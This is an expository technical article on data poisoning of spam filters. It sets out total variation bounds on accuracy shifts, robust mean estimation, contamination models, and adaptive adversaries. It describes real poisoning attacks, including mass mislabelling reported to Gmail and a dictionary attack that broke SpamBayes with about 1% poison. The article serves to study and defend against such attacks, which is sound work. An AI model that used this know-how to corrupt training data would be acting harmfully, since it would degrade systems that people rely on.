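# How data poisoning shifts a learned classifier: total variation bounds on accuracy

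## Clean data, poisoned data and what is being compared

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage, and dates the first known case to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters are a natural target because anyone can send them mail, and much of that mail later serves as training data. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described advanced spammer groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

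The mathematical study of poisoning compares the probability distribution of clean data with that of the data after tampering. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It limits how much a classifier's measured accuracy can differ between clean and corrupted data and, with further argument, how much damage training on the corrupted data can do to a classifier. These limits hold for every attack of a given size, including attacks not yet devised, but they are much weaker for small groups and single inputs.

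The running example is a spam filter. A mail provider trains it on a million messages, each marked as spam or legitimate, and an adversary has written 10,000 of them, or 1%.

### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is a pair (x, y). Here x is a message, usually reduced to a list of features such as the words in it, and y is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. A classifier is a rule h that gives a label h(x) to every possible input. Its error, as defined by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a pair drawn at random from the distribution of interest. Accuracy is one minus the error. The pairs that h gets wrong make up its error set,

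E_h = {(x, y) : h(x) ≠ y},

and the error of h under a distribution P is therefore P(E_h), the probability of a set. That way of writing it will matter, because the total variation distance also compares probabilities of sets.

The provider has only a sample, so it cannot compute P(E_h), but it can compute the training error, which is the share of training messages that h labels wrongly. Empirical risk minimisation chooses a classifier with the lowest training error from a class fixed in advance.

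Without the fixed class, the method can fail completely. For example, a filter could store every spam message in the training set, block exact copies and let everything else through. Its training error would be zero (unless the same message appears with both labels), but it would miss nearly all new spam. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build a memorising rule of this kind with zero training error and a true error of one half, the same as guessing.

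How large the class can safely be depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a filter counts the suspicious words in a message and blocks the message when the count exceeds a threshold. For any one message, some threshold blocks it and another passes it. But no threshold blocks a message with a count of 3 and passes one with a count of 7. The class of all thresholds therefore has VC dimension 1, although it has infinitely many members. Filters that block messages with a count between two bounds have VC dimension 2, because no interval includes the lowest and highest of three counts but excludes the middle one.

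With two features, such as the numbers of links and suspicious words, a filter might block every message inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The class of such filters has VC dimension 4. It can't be higher because, given any five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains every other point, so no filter in the class can block those points and pass a remaining one. In these cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter, built from a sine wave, whose VC dimension is infinite.

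The VC dimension d determines how much data the learner needs. If m examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and m is at least a constant times d/α², then with high probability every classifier in the class has a training error within α of its error on that distribution. For a fixed confidence level, the sampling error α is therefore of order √(d/m). With a VC dimension of 100 and a million messages, √(d/m) is 0.01, so the sampling error is some constant times one percentage point. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough.

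In the realisable case, some classifier in the class makes no error on clean data, and the number of examples needed to reach error α grows only like d/α, up to a logarithmic factor. In the agnostic case, there may be no such classifier. Spam filtering is agnostic in practice, because two people may receive identical offers that only one of them asked for, and a filter that uses only the text can't classify both correctly. In the agnostic case it therefore makes sense to measure excess error, which is the clean error of the chosen classifier minus the clean error of the best classifier in the class.

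### The clean and the corrupted distribution

All of this assumes that the training messages come from the same distribution as the messages the filter will later classify, and poisoning violates this assumption. Let P be the clean distribution, which produces the labelled messages the filter is meant to handle, and let Q be the corrupted distribution, from which the training messages in effect come once the adversary has acted. The poisoned fraction ε is the share of training examples that the adversary adds or replaces, which is 0.01 in the running example.

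P and Q are both distributions over message-label pairs, so comparing them covers several kinds of tampering. The Gmail spammers changed the labels and left the messages as they were. An adversary can also write strange messages that the provider then labels correctly. Either way, some pairs become more probable under Q than under P, and others less probable.

If the examples are still independent draws after poisoning, the guarantee about sampling error still holds, but it now applies to Q. A larger sample gives the provider a better estimate of how each filter performs on corrupted mail, but it does not reduce the gap between Q and P if the adversary's share stays at one in a hundred.

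Two fields studied this problem separately. In statistics, Peter Huber studied in 1964 how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when a fraction ε of the observations are gross errors. In our notation, his model is Q = (1 − ε)P + εN, where the poison distribution N is arbitrary. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, wrote that Huber's paper founded the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

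The starting point in learning theory is Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), in which each example is corrupted independently with a fixed probability and an adversary can choose what the corrupted example looks like. Kearns and Li adopted this model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They defended giving the adversary this freedom on the grounds that the theory assumes nothing about the distribution of clean examples, so assuming more about the errors is hard to justify. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with one in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

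### Total variation distance

An event is any set A of labelled examples, such as "messages marked as spam that mention a prize". The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

δ = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

(Strictly it is a supremum, the least number that no such difference exceeds.) When the possible outcomes z form a list, there is a second formula that is easier to compute,

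δ = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

and for distributions with densities an integral replaces the sum. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025), from a course on robust statistics, contains both forms and a proof that they agree. The factor of one half is there because probabilities always add up to one. Whatever some outcomes lose others must gain, so the plain sum counts every shift twice.

Suppose mail comes in only three kinds: personal letters and newsletters, which are legitimate, and advertisements, which are spam. Their probabilities, in that order, are P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on clean data and Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) after poisoning. P and Q agree on the empty event and the certain event, which leaves six events to check.

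| Event | Under P | Under Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Newsletter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Advertisement | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Letter or newsletter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Letter or advertisement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Newsletter or advertisement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The largest difference is 0.1. The second formula gives the same: ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

A distance of 0 means that P and Q are the same distribution, and a distance of 1 means that some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. The provider normally cannot measure δ, because that would require knowing the clean distribution. It has to infer an upper bound on δ from an upper bound on the poisoned fraction, and the method depends on what the adversary can change.

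### Three questions about accuracy

People who ask how much poisoning reduces accuracy may have any of three things in mind, and each needs its own argument.

They may mean the *measured accuracy of one fixed classifier*. Suppose the provider has a finished filter and tests it on mail that contains poison, so that only the test has changed. In the example with three kinds of mail, a filter that lets everything through misclassifies exactly the advertisements, so its error is 0.2 under P and 0.3 under Q. A filter that blocks newsletters and advertisements is wrong only on newsletters, so its error is 0.3 under both. A filter that blocks everything has an error of 0.8 under P and 0.7 under Q, so poison can also make a filter look better than it is. No filter's error can change by more than δ, which is 0.1 here, because the error is the probability of the set of mail the filter gets wrong, and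 δ is the largest difference between P and Q over all sets.

A provider usually cares more about the *clean accuracy of a classifier trained on corrupted data*. Here the poison also influences which filter the provider ends up with, so a limit on the change in each fixed filter's error is not enough on its own. Suppose filter g errs on 10 percent of clean mail and filter h on 11.5 percent, and the poisoning shifts probability δ = 0.01 from messages that only h gets wrong to messages that only g gets wrong. On the corrupted distribution g has an error of 11 percent and h of 10.5 percent, so empirical risk minimisation on a large enough sample will probably pick h. If it does, the clean error of the provider's filter rises by 1.5 percentage points, even though the poisoning changed each filter's measured error by one point.

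The answer also depends on how the learner uses its data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter, with messages that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The training set held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam. With 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the total, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it.

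Such a collapse is possible because SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, rather than looking for the classifier with the fewest errors. A word that occurs in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam has a raw spam score of 0. After 101 dictionary messages, that score rises to about 0.91, and the scores of thousands of other uncommon words rise at the same time. A theorem about empirical risk minimisation does not apply to a filter that works this way.

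Finally, the adversary may care only about *one input or one group*. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a customer never to see a rival's bid, and so sends the customer spam full of the rival's company, product and employee names. In their experiments, a well-informed attacker kept the target message out of the inbox 90 percent of the time. NIST also distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs, from attacks on a small set of chosen inputs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that the older theory, which began with Valiant, deals with the overall error rate. The paper treats attacks on specific test points as a harder problem.

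A limit on overall accuracy is of little use to the rival. If bids make up one message in 200, a filter could block every one of them and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

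## How far averages can move between two distributions

The accuracy of a finished filter is the average of a function that equals 1 for each labelled message the filter gets right and 0 for each one it gets wrong. A provider may track other averages too, such as message length or the time users spend on a message. A test function is any function that assigns a number to each example. If its values stay within a fixed range, the total variation distance δ limits how far its average can move between the clean distribution P and the corrupted distribution Q.

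### Bounded test functions

Let f be a test function with values between a and b, and write E_P[f] and E_Q[f] for its averages under P and Q. Then

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ (b − a)δ.

In the mail example, letters, newsletters and advertisements had probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under P and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) under Q, and δ was 0.1. Suppose users spend 60 seconds on a letter, 30 on a newsletter and none on an advertisement. The values span 60 seconds, so the average can move by at most 0.1 × 60 = 6 seconds. It moves by exactly that much, from 39 seconds under P to 33 under Q. If users instead spend 30 seconds on a letter and 60 on a newsletter, the average falls by only 3 seconds, from 33 to 30.

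One proof works with the densities p and q (for a list of outcomes, read probabilities for densities and sums for integrals). Let S be the set where p exceeds q. For any event A, the difference P(A) − Q(A) is the integral of p − q over A. This is largest when A contains every outcome with p > q and none with p < q, so S is the event with the largest difference, and P(S) − Q(S) = δ. Both densities integrate to one, so the surplus of q over p outside S must also be δ. Now split the difference between the averages:

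E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = ∫ over S of f·(p − q) − ∫ outside S of f·(q − p).

Over S, f is at most b and the weights p − q add up to δ, so the integral of f(p − q) is at most bδ. Outside S, f is at least a and the weights q − p add up to δ, so the integral of f(q − p) is at least aδ. The mean of f under P therefore exceeds its mean under Q by at most (b − a)δ, and swapping P and Q shows that the mean under Q exceeds the mean under P by at most the same amount.

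The same steps show when the average moves by the full amount: f must equal b wherever p exceeds q and a wherever q exceeds p. The indicator of S, which is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, is such a function, and its average moves by exactly δ. No smaller constant than b − a can therefore hold for every test function. (It is also possible to prove the inequality by cutting f into level sets, the events "f is at least t".)

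### The coupling proof

A coupling of P and Q is a random pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. X and Y may depend on each other in any way. For every coupling,

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E[f(X) − f(Y)].

The difference f(X) − f(Y) is zero when X and Y are equal, and at most b − a in absolute value when they differ. The averages of f(X) and f(Y) therefore differ by at most (b − a) times the probability that X and Y differ.

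How good this limit is depends on the coupling. If someone draws one message from P and another independently from Q in the mail example, the two are of different kinds with probability 0.65, and a limit of 0.65(b − a) is not much use. The best coupling makes X and Y agree as often as possible. The University of Washington lecture notes construct it from the overlap of the two distributions, min(p, q), which has total mass 1 − δ:

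1. With probability 1 − δ, draw Z from the density min(p, q)/(1 − δ) and set X = Y = Z.
2. With probability δ, draw X from the density (p − min(p, q))/δ and, independently, Y from (q − min(p, q))/δ.

X has the right distribution because its densities in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, sum to min(p, q) + (p − min(p, q)) = p. The same sum for Y gives q. In step 2, X always falls where p exceeds q and Y where q exceeds p, so they can't be equal. X and Y therefore differ with probability exactly δ. No coupling can make this probability smaller, because the average of the indicator of S changes by δ between p and q, and this change is at most the probability that X and Y differ.

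For the three kinds of mail, the overlap is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 0.9. With probability 0.9, the coupling makes X and Y the same kind of message. Otherwise, X is a letter and Y is an advertisement. Corrupted mail is therefore what the provider would see if someone replaced one in ten clean messages, always a letter, with an advertisement.

### What this means for a fixed classifier

For a fixed classifier h, the limit |P(E_h) − Q(E_h)| ≤ δ is the special case in which f is 1 on the error set and 0 elsewhere. The same limit holds for a randomised classifier, which outputs each label with a stated probability, because f is then the probability of a wrong label and still lies between 0 and 1. If a provider instead measures average loss, assigning 20 to blocking a legitimate message and 1 to letting spam through, that average can move by as much as 20δ.

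Both proofs compare averages of the same f, so the inequality applies only when the classifier does not depend on which distribution the provider uses to measure it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes does not contradict the inequality, because retraining on corrupted mail changes the classifier.

The change in a fixed classifier's error is the integral of q − p over the error set, so it reaches δ only if all the probability that shifts moves into that set or all of it moves out. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on pretrained models for tabular data, this limit is rarely tight on benchmark data because real shifts seldom line up with a classifier's mistakes.

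A deliberate shift can raise a classifier's error by nearly the maximum possible amount. Suppose a mail filter has a clean error of 10 percent, and an adversary who knows the filter supplies 1 percent of the test mail, all of it messages the filter gets wrong. The measured error is then 0.99 × 10 + 1 = 10.9 percent. This rise of 0.9 points is close to 1 point, the most that 1 percent poison can add to any filter's error.

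### Test functions without a limit

Some test functions, such as message length and the hinge loss that many learners minimise in training, have no largest value. For these, the range b − a is infinite, so the inequality does not limit how far the average can move.

The problem is real and not a weakness of the proof. Take Huber's model, Q = (1 − ε)P + εN, and let the poison N put all its mass at a distance M above the clean mean μ. The mean under Q is

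(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + M) = μ + εM.

The total variation distance is at most ε however large M is, so the mean can move without limit while δ stays small. If clean messages average 20 kilobytes and the adversary makes 1 percent of all messages 10,020 kilobytes long, the average rises to 120 kilobytes. In a sample, an adversary can move the average as far as they like by modifying a single point, as Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*.

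A limit reappears if the values are not too spread out under either distribution. Write X for the value of the test function, and suppose that its variance is at most σ² under P and also under Q. Then the two means differ by at most

2σ√(δ/(1 − δ)).

If the provider knows only that δ is at most ε, it can replace δ with ε, because the expression grows with δ. The proof combines a fact about deleting data with the overlap from the coupling construction.

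**Resilience.** Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a dataset or distribution resilient if its mean stays nearly the same when anyone deletes a small fraction of it, whichever fraction they choose. A bound on the variance is enough to guarantee this. Suppose someone keeps a share w(x) of the probability at each value x, where w(x) lies between 0 and 1, and keeps k = E[w] in total, with k at least 1 − δ. The mean then shifts by

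E[(X − μ)w]/k = E[(X − μ)(w − k)]/k.

The two sides are equal because X − μ averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from w changes nothing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most σ√(E[(w − k)²])/k. Since w is never more than 1, w² is at most w, and therefore

E[(w − k)²] = E[w²] − k² ≤ k − k² = k(1 − k).

The mean therefore shifts by at most σ√((1 − k)/k), which is at most σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). For example, deleting any 1 percent of a distribution with standard deviation σ moves its mean by at most about 0.1σ.

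Let R be the distribution with density min(p, q)/(1 − δ), from which the optimal coupling draws X and Y when they agree. R is what remains after deleting either a fraction δ of P (the excess of p over q) or a fraction δ of Q (the excess of q over p). Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call this the midpoint property of total variation distance. By resilience, the mean of R is within σ√(δ/(1 − δ)) of the mean of P and of the mean of Q. The means of P and Q are therefore at most 2σ√(δ/(1 − δ)) apart, which completes the proof.

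### How close the limit is to the truth

The University of Washington notes give an example that matches the limit up to a constant. Let σ = 1. P puts all its mass at 0, while Q puts mass 1 − ε at 0 and mass ε at 1/√ε. The variance is 0 under P and 1 − ε under Q, and the means differ by ε × 1/√ε = √ε. With ε = 0.01, the adversary moves 1 percent of the mass from 0 to 10 and the means differ by 0.1, while the limit is about 0.2. Placing the poison much further out would move the mean more but would also push the variance of Q above 1.

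The remaining factor of two depends on whether the adversary can remove clean data. If the adversary only adds poison, as in Huber's model, deleting the poison from Q leaves exactly P. A single use of resilience is enough, and the limit falls to σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or about 0.1005 in the example. An adversary who can also remove clean data can reach the full limit. This happens when both distributions put 1 − δ of their mass at 0, P puts the remaining δ at −t, and Q puts it at +t, with t = σ/√(δ(1 − δ)). Both variances equal σ², and the means differ by 2δt = 2σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.01 and σ = 1, t is about 10.05 and the means differ by about 0.201.

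A bound on the variance gives much weaker protection than a bound on the values. With 1 percent poison, the mean can move by at most a fifth of a standard deviation under a variance bound, and by at most a hundredth of the range if the values are bounded. Halving the limit under a variance bound requires cutting the poisoned fraction to about a quarter of its size. Stronger assumptions about rare, extreme values give intermediate protection. If the k-th moment is bounded, Steinhardt and colleagues show that deleting a fraction ε moves the mean by at most a constant times σε^(1 − 1/k). For k = 2 this limit grows with the square root of ε, and as k grows the exponent approaches 1.

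### Why well-behaved clean data are not enough

The variance limit requires both P and Q to be well behaved, and a provider can hope to know this only about P. If P is well behaved, deleting probability from it to get the overlap R barely moves the mean. But getting from R to Q means adding probability, and the adversary can put it anywhere, even a million standard deviations away, however well behaved P is. Zhu and colleagues describe deletion as "friendlier" than addition for this reason.

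With a different measure of distance, the variance of P would be enough. Markatou, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Distances and Their Role in Robustness*, show that chi-squared distances limit the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation. One version is

(E_Q[f] − E_P[f])² ≤ χ² · Var_P(f), where χ² = Σ (q − p)²/p.

In the mail example, χ² is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.2 = 0.07, so no average moves by more than √0.07, or about 0.26, clean standard deviations. For the reading times of 60, 30 and 0 seconds, the standard deviation is 23.4 seconds, which gives a limit of 6.2 seconds against an actual change of 6. However, the poisoned fraction does not bound χ². If the adversary sends even a few messages of a kind that never occurs in clean mail, p is zero for that kind and χ² is infinite. Total variation distance suits poisoning better because the poisoned fraction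 limits it whatever messages the adversary sends.

### Recovering the clean average

Most of Q still overlaps with P, so the provider can often estimate the clean mean well, though not by averaging all the data. This requires some assumption about the clean data because without one, as the University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the data are original or corrupted. For example, a few enormous messages might be poison or ordinary mail with videos attached.

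The median is the simplest remedy. For any t, the probability that a value is at most t differs by at most δ between P and Q, so the median of Q lies between the points below which P has probability ½ − δ and ½ + δ. If clean values are normal with standard deviation σ, the median of Q is therefore within σΦ⁻¹(½ + δ) of the clean mean, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This bound is about 2.5δσ for small δ, or 0.025σ at δ = 0.01, and it holds however far the poisoned values are from the clean ones.

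No method can guarantee a smaller error than the median does. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + δ) apart have total variation distance 2δ, so an equal mixture of the two is at distance δ from each. A provider who sees the mixture cannot tell which of the two was the clean distribution, and any estimate is off by at least half the gap for one of them, which is the error the median guarantees. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, also finds the median to be minimax optimal in Huber's model, meaning that its worst-case bias is the smallest possible.

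The median estimates the mean only if the clean distribution is symmetric, or nearly so. Message lengths are not: most messages are short and a few are very long, so the median lies well below the mean even without any poison. For such data the provider can clip extreme values instead. Choose a rough centre c, and replace every value above c + T by c + T and every value below c − T by c − T. The clipped values have a range of 2T, so poisoning moves their average by at most 2Tδ. Clipping also distorts the clean average. If s² is the clean average of (X − c)², this distortion is at most s²/(4T), because the excess of |X − c| over T is never more than (X − c)²/(4T). The total error is at most

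2Tδ + s²/(4T),

and the best choice, T = s/√(8δ), brings it down to s√(2δ). At δ = 0.01 the provider clips about 3.5s from the centre and the error is at most 0.14s. A smaller T would give the poison less influence but distort the clean data more.

Trimming works similarly but doesn't need a centre chosen in advance. The provider discards the highest and lowest 2ε fractions of the sample and averages the rest. The University of Washington notes prove that, if ε is below a quarter and the clean variance is at most σ², the error is at most a constant times σ√ε + σ/√n with probability 9/10, where n is the sample size. The adversary controls only a fraction ε of the sample, so each cut also removes at least the most extreme ε of the clean points on that side. By Chebyshev's inequality, few clean points lie further than a constant times σ/√ε from the mean. Any surviving poison is therefore within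 a distance of that order, and a fraction ε of such points can move the average only by about σ√ε. The poison in the example with mass at 1/√ε was at this distance.

### Projection onto well-behaved distributions

A more general method is minimum distance estimation, or projection, which Donoho and Liu analysed in 1988. The provider starts with a family 𝒢 of well-behaved distributions that it believes contains P, such as all distributions with variance at most σ². It then finds the distribution P̂ in 𝒢 that is closest to Q in total variation distance and reports the mean of P̂.

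P belongs to 𝒢 and is within δ of Q. Since P̂ is the member of 𝒢 closest to Q, it is also within δ of Q. By the triangle inequality, P and P̂ are at most 2δ apart. Q may have enormous outliers, but P and P̂ both have bounded variance, so the earlier limit for two such distributions applies to them, with 2δ in place of δ.

The modulus of continuity of 𝒢 at distance t is the largest difference in mean between two members of 𝒢 whose total variation distance is at most t. The error of projection is at most the modulus at 2δ. For the family with variance at most σ², that is

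2σ√(2δ/(1 − 2δ)),

provided that δ is below ½. At δ = 0.01 it is about 0.29σ. The mixture argument for the median works here too: take two members of 𝒢 that are 2δ apart, let Q be their equal mixture, and any method must err by at least half the difference between their means. No method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.14σ, and projection is within a factor of two of the best possible. The provider does not need to know δ to use it.

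Projection needs some adjustment for finite samples, because the total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is 1. The sample puts all its mass on points that have probability zero under the distribution. Zhu and colleagues either use a weaker distance, which compares only threshold events, or enlarge the family to include the clean sample itself.

Steinhardt and colleagues work directly with the sample. An adversary adds εn points to (1 − ε)n clean ones, and the provider searches for any subset of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient. That subset and the clean set each leave out only εn of the n points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. Each set's mean is close to the mean of the shared points, so the two means are close to each other. The subset may still contain some poison, but that poison hardly affects its mean. The argument requires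 ε to be below ½, because an adversary who controls half the points can add a shifted copy of the clean data, and the provider can't tell which copy is real.

This search takes exponential time, which matters most when each example has many features and the provider wants the mean of every feature. Kamath reviews the options for normal data in d dimensions. Taking the median of each feature separately is quick, but the error due to poison can grow like ε√d, which with 10,000 features is a hundred times larger than in one dimension. Tukey's median, a generalisation that uses projections of the data in every direction, keeps this error of order ε but is NP-hard to compute. In 2016 two groups found polynomial-time methods that avoid most of the growth with dimension, and one of these methods has error due to poison of order ε√(log(1/ε)) in any dimension.

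The efficient methods rely on the connection between variance and the mean. Kamath states this connection as a lemma for normal data. If the clean sample is resilient in its mean and covariance, and the corrupted sample does not have unusually large variance in any direction, then the plain average of the corrupted sample is close to the clean mean. Poison that moves the average far must therefore make the variance unusually large in some direction, and the provider can check for this without knowing which points are poisoned.

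## From a fraction of poisoned examples to a distance

To use these limits, the provider has to convert an upper bound on the poisoned fraction into an upper bound on δ. The conversion depends on whether the adversary adds, deletes, relabels or replaces messages.

### Adding poison

Under mixture contamination, which is Huber's model, Q = (1 − ε)P + εN. Subtracting P from both sides leaves Q − P = ε(N − P), so the probability of every event changes by ε times the difference between its probabilities under N and P. The distance is therefore

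δ = ε · TV(P, N),

where TV(P, N) is the total variation distance between clean mail and poison. No total variation distance exceeds 1, so δ is at most ε. It equals ε when the poison never occurs in clean mail, as with messages that contain a whole dictionary. Poison that overlaps with ordinary mail shifts the distribution by less, and poison with exactly the clean distribution does not shift it at all.

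An adversary who can only add messages cannot produce every corrupted distribution, because each kind of message keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its clean probability. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give this as an equivalent definition of the model: Q is a mixture contamination of P exactly when Q(z) ≥ (1 − ε)P(z) for every outcome z.

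In the example with three kinds of mail, where P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), letters fell to 80 percent of their clean probability, so an adversary who only adds mail needs ε = 0.2. The poison must then be 30 percent newsletters and 70 percent advertisements. Its distance from P is 0.5, and the formula gives δ = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before. An adversary who can replace messages gets the same Q by replacing one message in ten, which is half the fraction needed when only adding mail. If Q contains no letters, no amount of added poison can produce it.

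### Deleting and relabelling

Suppose the adversary removes a whole set of labelled messages whose clean probability is ε, for example by keeping the provider from collecting any mail from certain senders. This set has probability ε under P and 0 under Q. The probability of every other message rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), because the probabilities must add up to one. The deleted set is therefore the event whose probability changes most, and the distance is exactly ε. Deleting all newsletters in the example gives δ = 0.3. If the adversary deletes only some messages of each kind, the distance can be smaller, and deleting mail at random leaves the distribution unchanged.

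Deletion is the reverse of addition. If D is the distribution of the deleted messages, then P = (1 − ε)Q + εD, so the clean distribution P is a mixture contamination of the corrupted distribution Q. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) defines the cost of deletion this way.

An adversary who changes only labels does not change the distribution of messages, but moves probability between the pairs (x, 1) and (x, 0). If all the flips for a given message go in the same direction, δ equals the flipped mass. For example, spammers who get 1 percent of all mail relabelled from spam to legitimate produce δ = 0.01. Flips of the same message in opposite directions cancel, so relabelling 1,000 spam copies of an offer as legitimate and 1,000 legitimate copies as spam leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged.

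### Replacing

Replacement contamination allows any Q within total variation distance δ of P. Every such Q is the result of a deletion followed by an addition. The deletion turns P into R, the rescaled overlap of P and Q, and the addition mixes in poison N in proportion to the excess of q over p:

Q = (1 − δ)R + δN.

In the mail example, the adversary deletes a fifth of the letters, which leaves R = (4/9, 3/9, 2/9). The adversary then mixes in new advertisements so that the added ones make up 10 percent of the result, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The University of Washington notes describe replacing examples in a finite sample as the same two steps.

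The advantage an adversary gains from being able to delete examples as well as add them depends on the task. Vallinayagam and colleagues studied one of the simplest tasks, deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. They found that, up to a constant factor, this takes no more data when the adversary replaces a fraction ε of the examples than when it adds a fraction 2ε. No smaller multiple of ε works for every pair of distributions.

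A factor of two in ε can still matter. For some pairs of distributions, even a relative increase in ε close to zero raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor. A test tuned to an ε that is slightly too small can also fail completely, with error probabilities that add up to nearly 1 as the sample grows. A provider who is unsure of ε should therefore choose a higher value, even though this can require a lot more data.

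The formula for the poisoned fraction also depends on the type of attack. If an adversary adds k messages to n clean ones, the fraction is k/(n + k). If they replace or relabel k of n messages, it is k/n. In the running example, 10,000 poisoned messages join 990,000 clean ones, so ε is 0.01. The two formulas give nearly the same result for small attacks, but adding 250,000 messages to a million clean ones gives 20 percent, while replacing 250,000 out of a million gives 25 percent. An adversary who can only add messages must add as many as there are clean ones to control half of the training set.

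### Reading a poisoned test set

When the adversary only adds mail, the provider can say more about a fixed classifier h than the general limit does. Write err_P(h) for its error under P. The error is the probability of the error set, and the probability of any set under a mixture is the mixture of its probabilities, so

err_Q(h) = (1 − ε) err_P(h) + ε err_N(h).

The measured error changes by exactly ε(err_N(h) − err_P(h)), and the largest possible increase usually differs from the largest possible decrease. For a filter with a clean error of 2 percent, 3 percent poison can raise the measured error by up to 2.94 percentage points but can lower it by at most 0.06.

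Suppose a provider tests its filter on 10,000 messages, of which it believes 300 are poison, and finds 400 errors. The measured error is 4 percent and the contamination is 3 percent. If the filter got every poisoned message wrong, only 100 of the errors fall on the 9,700 clean messages, so the error on clean mail is about 1.0 percent. If it got every poisoned message right, all 400 errors are on clean mail and the error is about 4.1 percent. In general, the clean error lies between

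(err_Q − ε)/(1 − ε) and err_Q/(1 − ε),

with 0 as the lower limit if ε exceeds the measured error. The same range holds if the provider knows only that ε is *at most* 3 percent, because a smaller ε makes the range narrower.

The range from 1.0 to 4.1 percent comes from not knowing which messages are poison, so a larger test set does not narrow it. Testing on more mail only reduces the standard error, which is about 0.2 points with 10,000 messages. The provider can narrow the range by learning something about the poison. An adversary who wants the filter to look bad will send messages that it gets wrong, which puts the clean error near the bottom of the range. A spammer who wants a weak filter to pass its test will send messages that it gets right, which puts the clean error near the top.

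The upper end is also valid only if nobody removed clean mail. If the adversary can replace 3 percent of the test mail, the provider can conclude only that the clean error is within 3 points of 4 percent, so it could be as high as 7 percent. It reaches 7 percent if all the messages the adversary removes are ones the filter gets wrong and all the replacements are ones it gets right.

### Adversaries who see the sample

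So far the adversary has chosen Q before the provider draws independent messages from it. Such an adversary is called oblivious. An adaptive adversary sees the clean sample first and then decides which examples to change and how.

An adaptive adversary with a slightly larger budget can do anything an oblivious one can. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be clean draws from P. For each Xᵢ, the adversary draws Yᵢ from the conditional distribution of Y given X = Xᵢ under the optimal coupling of P and Q. In the mail example, this means turning each letter into an advertisement with probability 0.2 and leaving everything else unchanged. Y₁, …, Yₙ are then independent draws from Q.

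Each Yᵢ differs from Xᵢ with probability δ, independently of the others, so the adversary changes δn examples on average. By a Chernoff bound, for c between 0 and 1, the probability of more than (1 + c)δn changes is at most

exp(−c²δn/(2 + c)).

With a million messages and δ = 0.01, the adversary makes 10,000 changes on average, and the probability of more than 10,500 is at most about five in a million. A sample from Q is almost always a clean sample with at most slightly more than δn changes, so a learner that withstands every adaptive attack of that size also withstands the oblivious one.

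The converse fails for some algorithms. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that receives a long series of fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can change the bias of the coin, but the algorithm will still accept about one time in a hundred. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and make the algorithm accept every time by changing at most 50 tosses. So not every algorithm performs equally well against both adversaries. The remaining question is whether an algorithm that withstands only oblivious attacks can be repaired.

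### How random subsampling helps

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proposed a simple fix. If the algorithm needs n examples, the learner collects a larger set of m examples, the adaptive adversary corrupts that set, and the algorithm runs on n examples chosen from it at random. The adversary can see all m examples but doesn't know which ones the algorithm will use. In the coin example, an adversary who has arranged the total number of heads has almost no control over the number of heads in a small random subsample.

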